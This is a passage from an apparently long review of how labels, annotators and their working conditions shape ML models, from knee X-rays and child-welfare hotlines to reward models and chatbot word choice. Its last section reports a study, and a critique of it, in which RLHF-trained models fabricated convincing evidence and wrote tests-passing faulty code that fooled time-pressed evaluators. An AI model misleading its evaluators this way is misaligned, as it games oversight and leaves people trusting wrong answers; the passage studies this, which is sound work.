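With radiologists' grades as the measure of severity, the gap shrank only 9%, to 9.7 points. With the model's score, it shrank 43%, to 6.1 points. The model's score also explained 32% of the gap between lower-income and other patients, compared with 16% for the grades, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8%. Much of the extra pain therefore had a visible source in the knee that the grades did not capture.

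The network's score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race and social status, and it did so better than the grades within each group. This is evidence that the network was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for that reason. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A model trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while models trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. Even the model trained without Black patients did better than the grades, which suggests that learning from patients' reports was a large part of the gain.

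The model is still a poor guide to any individual's pain. Its score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the X-ray it used. In a simulation that replaced the grade with the model's score, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test whether those patients would benefit from an operation.

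### When the official outcome is also misleading

Even when developers train a tool on what happened to people instead of what workers decided about them, those decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can see. A hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

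De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, study it at a child-abuse hotline. A call worker listens to each report and decides whether to send a social worker to the home. If nobody visits, nobody observes the outcome of an investigation. The developer wants to know

P(harm | the family's record)

but the data show only

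P(harm | the family's record, and a worker chose to investigate)

Suppose 100 calls concern families with identical records. Workers investigate the 40 in which the caller sounds most alarmed, and find harm in 30% of them. If they had investigated the other 60, they would have found it in 5%. The true rate across all 100 calls is 15%, but a model that has only the records and the 40 results will predict 30% for every family with that record.

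One common correction gives more weight to investigated cases of the kinds that workers rarely investigate. If they investigate a tenth of the calls of some type, each investigated call counts ten times. This would not help with the 100 families, because their records are identical and the difference lies in the caller's voice. It also fails if workers never investigate a certain type of call, because there are no cases to give extra weight to. Experienced workers create this gap when they confidently dismiss every call of a certain type.

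An outcome can also be fully visible and still be the wrong one to predict. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use "target variable bias" for the mismatch between what a model predicts and what the decision-maker cares about. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a model that predicted future healthcare costs to identify patients who needed extra care. American hospitals and insurers typically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model could rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones.

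A worker's help can hide the risk. If a social worker prevents a crisis by visiting a struggling family and arranging support, the file records no crisis. A model trained to predict crises from such files will learn that similar families are low risk, and may advise against the kind of visit that prevented the crisis.

### Learning from call workers where they agree

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year. The county gives its call workers a risk score for each family, which estimates the chance that an investigation will end with the child's removal from the home. The county chose to predict removal because it is serious and depends less on one person's opinion. But a child can be at risk without needing to leave home, and call workers are supposed to identify those children too.

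De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced the score. They trained one model to predict removal within two years and another to predict call workers' decisions. They then tested both models on two outcomes that neither had been trained to predict: whether the social worker who visited found the report justified, and whether the agency offered the family services. The model of workers' decisions was much better at identifying cases with these outcomes, while the model of removals was much better at predicting removals. The call workers had been paying attention to risks that removals did not capture.

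Copying every decision would copy the workers' mistakes as well, so the researchers looked for cases in which workers reliably agreed. They could not measure agreement directly because only one worker had handled each call. Shifts were a further complication: if one person takes most of the calls late on Saturday nights, a pattern in those decisions may be that person's habit and nobody else's. Their method has four steps:

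1. Train a model to predict workers' decisions from the families' records, and pick out the calls for which it is at least 95% sure of the decision.
2. For each of these calls, estimate how the prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Repeat this for every worker.
3. Keep the calls for which no worker would make a noticeable difference, or for which the influence is spread over several workers who mostly pull in the same direction.
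4. Use the workers' decision as the training label for those calls and the official outcome for all the others, and train the final model on the mixture.

The method accounts for information that only the call worker has. If a decision depended on something the caller said, the records alone would not predict it with 95% certainty, and the call would keep its official outcome. If the official outcome misses risks but seldom raises false alarms, a developer can also choose to copy only one kind of decision, such as decisions to investigate.

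On the hotline data, the combined model found considerably more of the justified reports and the families offered services than the official-outcome model did, and predicted removals about as well. The racial balance of the highest-scored calls differed very little between the two models. Calls involving a Black child made up 40% of all calls, 49% of the official-outcome model's highest-scored quarter, and 50% of the combined model's.

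These extra outcomes are a useful check, but they are not independent of the workers being checked, because they exist only for calls that those workers chose to investigate. They also reflect other professionals' judgment, since a social worker decides whether a report was justified and the agency decides whether to offer services. If call workers and social workers share a blind spot, the combined model could learn it and still do well on this test.

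The researchers simulated this risk using real patients' vital signs, an invented rule for who needed priority care, and 20 imaginary triage workers. They measured how often each model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not. A model trained only on hospital admissions did so 80% of the time. Adding the decisions on which workers agreed raised this to 86%, even in versions of the simulation where the workers' decisions alone were a worse guide than chance.

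The researchers then made the workers biased against women. When every worker turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the combined model still scored 81%, because an 80% tendency falls short of the 95% certainty the method requires. When half the workers turned away all women, it scored 82%. But when all of them did, the method treated the bias as expertise and the score fell to 60%. Workers can agree because they share knowledge or because they share a prejudice, so someone who knows the field has to judge which it is. The method also does not settle when expertise should prevail over the end user's own view.

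### An assistant that learned from the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats labeled by whether the agent resolved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant therefore learned to suggest what the best agents tended to say.

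The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. One possible reason is that the assistant's suggestions, which came largely from people like them, were on average no better than what they would have written themselves.

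The study also measured some effects on customers, who were more polite in the chats and less likely to ask for a manager. Their net promoter score, which comes from a survey asking whether they would recommend the company, did not change significantly on average. Customers of weaker agents probably got better help, but much of the overall gain was in speed, which saves the company money whether or not customers notice. The survey also covers only customers who answer it, and a problem that the company counts as resolved can return a week later.

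Because the developer had evidence of which agents got good results, favoring those agents' choices was more careful than learning equally from everyone. But this approach depends on how results are measured. If the company had ranked agents only by how quickly they ended chats, the assistant would have learned to end chats quickly.

The approach may also become less reliable as it succeeds. If the developer retrains the assistant on newer chats, many of the replies will be its own earlier suggestions that agents accepted. The data will then contain fewer solutions that agents worked out themselves, and weak suggestions they accepted out of habit will look like good practice.

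### When the tool has influenced the people who check it

The same circularity can affect the labels that developers use to measure accuracy. Medical annotation is slow and expensive, so some developers have less expert annotators label images with an AI tool's help. Suppose annotators working alone would agree with the tool on a share a of the images, and switch to the tool's answer on a share c of the rest. If the developer then uses their labels to test the tool, its measured accuracy will be

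a + c × (1 − a)

If a tool is actually 70% accurate and annotators give way on a fifth of their disagreements with it, it will appear to be 76% accurate without having improved. Training the next version on these labels would also teach it some of the current version's mistakes.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested a related problem, in which the same collection of labels is used both to train a tool and to score the people who use it. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once with an AI tool and once without it, four weeks apart, and about half used the tool first. The X-rays came from the same research programme as those in Pierson and colleagues' study. The tool was trained on that programme's public labels, and the researchers chose the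 images so that it would be right on 70% of them.

Judged by the public labels, students were right 60.4% of the time without the tool and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the X-rays without seeing the public labels. This panel found 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to call positive or negative. On the remaining 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

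The difference came mostly from the ambiguous images. Students changed their answers after seeing the tool's in 243 of 2,550 decisions. Measured against the public labels, these changes raised their accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 ambiguous images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. The tool had moved students towards the public label on images where the panel could not say which answer was right. When the researchers kept all 50 images, the tool's benefit almost disappeared if they counted the ambiguous ones as healthy, and was small and not statistically significant if they counted them as diseased.

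The experiment shows that a tool can appear to help people mainly because it teaches them the conventions of the labels used to score them. It does not show that the public labels were wrong. The panel members often disagreed with one another before they discussed the images, and they tended to give higher grades than the public labels, so they may simply have been stricter. The tool and the public labels also did not seem to share the same errors, since the tool matched the public label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with that label and on 82% of the others. The students' answers never became training data or part of either set of labels, so the study did not test the full loop in which a tool shapes the labels used to evaluate it.

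The study's software made students record their own diagnosis before they saw the tool's answer, a feature that would help in a real annotation project. Those first answers were as accurate as the ones students gave without the tool, so collecting them did no harm. A developer who keeps both answers can test the tool against the first, which the tool has not influenced, and compare the two to see how often people switched to the tool's answer.

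## Does it matter who the annotators are?

Annotators disagree even when no tool has influenced them, because people have different ideas of what is rude, dangerous or kind. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions finished language models reflect by comparing the models' answers to public opinion surveys with those of different groups of Americans. The models were closer to some groups than to others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses a version of their test, OpinionQA, that has 493 questions and covers 60 groups.

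Such tests compare whole distributions of answers, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The men chose 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The usual measure is

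similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of points on the scale and the distance is how many steps one group's answers would have to move, on average, to match the other's. Here the distance is one step, so the similarity is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A model can resemble one group for reasons unrelated to its annotators, such as who wrote the text it first learned from. Showing that the annotators caused the resemblance requires separate evidence that different groups rate answers differently, that models trained on their ratings behave differently, and that end users get something different as a result.

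### How differently do groups rate?

Before 2025, much of the research on this question built datasets that keep each person's rating instead of merging the ratings into one label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) collected ratings of hate speech in tweets and linked what people found toxic to their beliefs as well as their identities. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 627 of those tweets. The annotators were unanimous on only 2% of them, and on 63% no rating received more than half the votes.

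Three later datasets became standard. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), a varied group of people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, because earlier safety work had largely neglected differences between populations. POPQUORN (2023) contains 45,000 ratings from 1,484 Americans on offensiveness, politeness and other tasks. For PRISM (2024), people in many countries chatted with AI models and compared their answers. The sizes below come from *SimBench* (2025), *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

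| Dataset | People | Material | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 173, US and India | 990 conversations | about 72 |
| DICES-350 | 104, US | 350 conversations | about 103 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262, US | 1,500 Reddit comments | about 9 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 506, US | 3,718 emails | about 7 |
| PRISM | 1,500, international | 27,172 comparisons | 1 |

DICES lets researchers compare how different groups rate the same conversations. But with 72 raters, there are only about 36 from each country. If roughly half of each group calls an answer unsafe, a gap of less than about 23 percentage points on a single conversation could be due to chance. Researchers can detect smaller differences only by looking across many conversations.

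In POPQUORN, the group differences are modest. Occhipinti and colleagues' figures, converted to its five-point scale, show that Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.21 points above the overall average and White annotators' were 0.07 points below it. For comparison, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.76 for the offensiveness scores. Men and women barely differed. Each comment had about nine raters, so some of the racial gap could come from chance differences in which comments each group rated.

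PRISM's participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they valued qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety in an answer. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings across nine traits and found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation. The paper also found differences in which answers people chose, which matters because people's choices may not match the values they state. Only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English, so the sample is less international than it sounds.

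For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that some would be bad. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

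These percentages sound larger than they are because they come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates changes in odds. If 30% of women call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 26% of men do. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups that Ali and colleagues went on to compare.

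### Training models on different groups' feedback

Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of these ratings from two groups, such as women and men, and used DPO to tune one copy of a model on each group's ratings. They did this with seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers.

Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. The training method and the amount of data were the same for both groups in each comparison, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model.

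It is harder to say what the models learned. Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on their feedback lower scores for it. These participants may have been more lenient, or they may have recognised emotional awareness in answers where GPT-4o-mini did not. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its scores reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness, it will give lower scores to a model that has learned another group's idea.

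The way the researchers processed the ratings mattered at least as much as who gave them. This is how far each method reduced the toxicity score, compared with a model that had no such training:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
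| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since people disagreed on 85% of the answers and requiring unanimity would have left only about 260 of the 1,761. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer because both give one rating per answer, and averages still did better by 0.071. An average reflects some of the disagreement in a 2–1 split, which a majority vote records as if everyone had agreed.

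However, a less toxic model does not necessarily represent people better, because some raters found the answers harmless. The method that lowers toxicity the most may follow those raters' views less closely than any other method does.

Existing reward models also agree with some groups more than others. Li and colleagues tested nine public reward models on the PRISM comparisons and measured how often each model scored the participant's preferred answer higher. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, while the equivalent gap for gender was 1 to 6 points. These ranges exaggerate the contrast between religion and gender, because a gap between extremes tends to be larger when there are many groups and some are small, as with religion.

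Two of the nine reward models shared a base model but were trained on different preference data, and their religious gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points. This suggests the data matter, although the two datasets probably differed in their prompts and answers as well as their annotators.

Elle examined seven public reward models, mostly in 2024, by having them score every possible answer to the OpinionQA questions and converting the scores into probabilities. The models differed in how closely they matched the public as a whole, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

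That result is surprising, because AI models that rate text tend to be closest to college graduates. The measure may explain part of it, since a reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly even probabilities, which will resemble any evenly divided group. Elle also did not compare reward models trained on different people's feedback, so the shared leanings could come from the text the models learned from before annotators were involved.

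### A panel can only choose among the answers it sees

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a perfectly representative panel of annotators cannot express its preferences if the candidate answers are all alike. In the kind of example they use, someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. One annotator would want the chatbot to offer religious comfort, and another would prefer secular advice. If all four candidate answers are secular, the religious annotator picks the least bad one, and that choice is recorded as a preference for a secular answer.

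Researchers surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between prepared answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. 21 language models then answered the same prompts. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered the preferences of only 41% of people. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, so many of the other 59% might still accept a balanced answer.

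When the models wrote sets of four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. To give annotators 1,000 chances to choose such an answer, a developer would need about 6,700 sets, no matter how religious the annotators were. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the figure to 60%, so about 1,700 sets would be enough.

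Researchers tested how the variety of answers affects training by having an AI judge pick whichever answer best fitted a chosen value, then tuning models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the tuned models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the preference became learnable, but not that real annotators would express it so consistently.

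The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly. The average annotator made about 65 comparisons. In Anthropic's older public dataset, 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, or almost 1,500 each.

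Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by religion. Religion was associated with some of the largest differences in PRISM and is central to the example of the grieving user.

### Does the difference reach end users?

None of these experiments gave the differently trained models to ordinary users. Ali and colleagues used AI judges to score the answers, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Elle studied reward scores. Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect on users, because PRISM's participants compared answers to prompts they had written themselves. When a reward model matches one group's choices less often, it more often gives the higher score to the answer those people liked less. But Li and colleagues did not train chatbots with these reward models to see whether the same people were worse off, and they acknowledge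 that their measures may miss later harm to users.

The size of an average difference also does not show how much it matters. If toxicity runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.035 could mean that every answer is more toxic by an amount too small to notice, or that one answer in 29 goes from harmless to extremely toxic. Mixing feedback from many sources would reduce such a difference, while strong reinforcement learning could enlarge it.

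A direct test would be to train one model on women's feedback and another on men's, then let women and men use both without knowing which is which. If each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, the annotators' gender would matter to end users. If both groups preferred the same model, one set of feedback would have been better. If neither group had a preference, the difference would probably be too small to matter to most people, though it could affect a few.

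### Individuals differ more than groups do

Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing which annotator gave a rating helps predict it much more than knowing the annotator's demographic group. They combined five datasets, including DICES-350 and parts of POPQUORN, for a total of about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

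For annotators whose other ratings the model had already seen, demographic details improved its predictions a little, and each annotator's identification number improved them far more. Giving the model both worked no better than giving it the number alone. For new annotators, demographic details barely helped. Most of the improvement from demographic details had come from people with rare combinations of traits in the data, so the model had been using the traits to recognise individuals.

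The study covered only Americans and only four traits, which did not include politics or religion. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues that found the opposite, that demographics were more useful than identification numbers. But the check on rare combinations by Orlikowski and colleagues is persuasive because it explains why demographics can seem useful when the same annotators appear in both the training and test data.

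These findings are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose two equal-sized groups differ by 0.28 points on average, as Black and White annotators did on offensiveness, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Group membership would then account for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so knowing someone's group would barely help predict their rating. Replacing one group with the other would still shift the pool's average rating.

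This limits what a developer can gain by matching a panel to census categories. With the same 0.28-point gap, replacing White annotators with Black annotators to raise the Black share of a panel from 13% to 26% would raise its average offensiveness rating by less than 0.04 points. Chance can matter more in a small panel. If people's usual strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, chance differences in who gets hired would typically shift the average of a 40-person panel by about 0.08 points, and that of a 3,600-person panel by about 0.008. A developer with 40 annotators would therefore gain more from hiring extra people than from perfecting the demographic balance, while with thousands the balance matters more.

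A balanced panel is still worth having, because a developer cannot find out that a group objects to something if nobody from that group is on the panel. But one or two people cannot speak for their whole group, especially when its members disagree as much as Ali and colleagues' participants did. Recruiting people with different views on the subject may help. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on labelling sexism in which annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics.

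If developers recorded who gave each rating, they could also learn each annotator's tastes, but they would still have to find out which end users share those tastes.

### Whose judgement do AI raters resemble?

When an AI model replaces human annotators, it still matters whose judgement its labels reflect. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate POPQUORN texts without telling them whose view to take. The models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. They were also 0.01 points further away for each year of an annotator's age, or 0.4 points further from a 65-year-old's ratings than from a 25-year-old's. Gender made no significant difference, and demographics explained little of the distance overall.

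Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar pattern in 23 open-weight models that rated offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Every instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) gave ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, and closer to those of college graduates than to those of people with less education. The average difference between a model's similarity to White annotators and its similarity to Black annotators was 0.047 for these models and 0.089 for base models, which lack that training. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about a third of the ratings one step further from the annotators' ratings.

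Lai and colleagues looked beyond the United States, using offensiveness ratings from annotators in many regions. They compared the ratings of four small models with those of ten groups of annotators. The models' ratings were usually least similar to those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. These men were the largest group in the pool, which shows that recruiting more people from a group does not bring an AI rater closer to that group unless it is trained on their ratings.

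The difference was modest. In most comparisons, about 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The results were almost identical across models, so Lai and colleagues suspect that the models share a bias from their early training text. Alternatively, their method may be too coarse to tell the models apart, because it summarises each model and annotator in three numbers.

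Occhipinti and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to tell the AI rater to answer as a member of a particular group. For instruction-tuned models, this had almost no effect on average, but it helped for some groups and hurt for others. Across the three tasks, the models moved slightly closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where a model told to answer as a Black annotator became 0.074 less similar to real Black annotators than with no instruction. For Black women, the loss was 0.087.

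The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but telling a model to answer as one raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. These increases moved the models further from real people's ratings. The models' politeness ratings started too low, so raising them often improved the match, even when the named group did not rate emails as more polite than average.

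Demographic prompts had little effect on reward models in Elle's experiments, and most of the models matched the target group better without one. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models moved slightly closer to every group they were told to represent, so they suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven results. Annotators' examples and preferences usually enter a model during instruction tuning, but the researchers did not test which part of it was responsible.

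## How do annotators' pay, instructions and time pressure show up in a model?

Annotators' ratings depend on their working conditions as well as their opinions. A typical annotator works through a queue of tasks, using a rulebook that defines a good answer. She has little time for each task, and a manager checks how often her ratings match other people's.

If each comparison paid $2, an annotator who spent ten minutes on each would earn $12 an hour, while one who skimmed each in two minutes would earn $60. Test items like the ones Scale AI used discourage skimming, but they also give annotators a reason to choose whatever they expect others to choose. This does little harm when annotators are checking a sum, but when they are judging whether a joke is offensive, those with unusual views can protect their income by hiding those views.

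### The contractors who rate Google's answers

Hourly pay removes the incentive to skim, but a tight time limit can bring it back. The Guardian's *How Thousands of Overworked, Underpaid Humans Train Google's AI to Seem Smart* (2025) describes people who rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. They include teachers, writers and people with PhDs, and earn $16 to $21 an hour. Some had to finish dozens of tasks a day, in about ten minutes each.

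In December 2024, according to the Guardian, Google stopped letting raters skip topics they knew little about. A rater with no medical training can tell whether a health answer is clear and polite, but probably not whether the dose it recommends is right. If she has to rate it anyway, she is likely to reward the qualities she can judge.

Google also used to bar Gemini from using racial slurs at all, but from February 2025 it let the model repeat a slur that the user had already typed. A rater who objected would still have to mark such an answer as acceptable. This behaviour comes from Google's rule, so a more diverse panel of raters following the same rule would not change it.

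Google told the Guardian that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The ratings could still have an indirect effect, for example by helping Google decide which version of a model to release. GlobalLogic's workers also edit and rewrite Gemini's answers, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to trace any of Gemini's behaviour to this work.

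GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 of these workers in 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Workers who can lose their jobs without warning have little reason to challenge a bad instruction. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems of American data workers. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning against low pay.

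These conditions matter for the workers' sake, whatever their effect on AI models. Showing that they affect a model takes separate evidence.

### Did annotators teach chatbots their favourite words?

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "nuanced", far more than people do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether annotators' preferences could be the cause. They compared a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 Base, with its Instruct version, which Meta had also trained on human preferences. Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest.

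Base used the verb "underscore" 4 times per million words, and Instruct used it 125 times. The rate for "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, although 0.6 represents only about one use in the whole sample. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those more often than the original human abstracts did. The overuse therefore seems to arise in the later stages of training. Preference training is a plausible cause, but Meta also trained Instruct to follow instructions, use tools and respond safely.

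Juzek and Ward then created pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained:

1. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set.
2. The researchers discarded abstracts of the wrong length and any that contained one of 21 well-known "AI words", such as "delve".
3. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up points for its words. A word's points were (Instruct's rate − Base's rate) / (10 × Base's rate).
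4. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract, and kept 30 pairs with large gaps in score and similar lengths.

A word that Instruct used 11 times as often as Base added one point, while one use of "nuanced" added 8.3. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7.

AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people there, all from countries where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. After exclusions, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

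This preference is statistically significant in a simple test that treats every rating as independent. But the ratings came from only 213 people, who judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size. The model's tiny reported p-value comes from comparing the preference with 0% instead of 50%, the relevant baseline.

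If the preference is real, it could still matter, because reinforcement learning with a typical penalty could multiply the odds of the favoured style by between 2.6 and about 15,000.

A bigger problem for the explanation is that "nuanced" rose more than any other word, yet participants seemed to dislike it. They chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. If Meta's annotators had disliked it too, preference training should have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants, as "delve" does to many readers. This is plausible, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

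Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks. Such rates are common in online studies, and keeping people who had not read the abstracts would have added noise. If the excluded participants chose at random, including them would reduce the overall preference to about 51.3%. However, the exclusions removed many of the most hurried participants, who could have helped test one of the paper's explanations, that hurried annotators treat certain words as a sign of quality.

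An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), was less conclusive. They recruited 201 people in India and analysed 607 ratings of abstracts with and without overused words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error was about 4 points, too large to reliably detect a preference as small as the one in the later experiment. Participants did dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, choosing the alternative about 58% of the time. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to work particular words into the text, which probably made some abstracts worse.

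The researchers found no support for the popular theory that chatbots learned "delve" from the dialects of English that annotators speak, such as Nigerian English. Neither experiment compared annotators with typical chatbot users, so neither can show that annotators like words such as "delve" more than users do.

### Can a model learn to fool an evaluator in a hurry?

A more serious risk is that hurried evaluators reward wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The 35 evaluators hired through Upwork to judge the passage answers had three minutes per question, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program.

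The training barely made the answers more accurate, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

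A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the explanation for these results. They inspected the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model being trained could not have worked out the answers to 86–88% of questions from what remained. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

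Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. With the shortened passages and the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer setup accounts for part of the difference. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluations.

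The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the problem. The human results still show that people with three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens are easy to mislead. Even before the training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every evaluator had a time limit, so the experiment doesn't measure how much extra time would have helped.

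### Would the same annotator give the same rating again?

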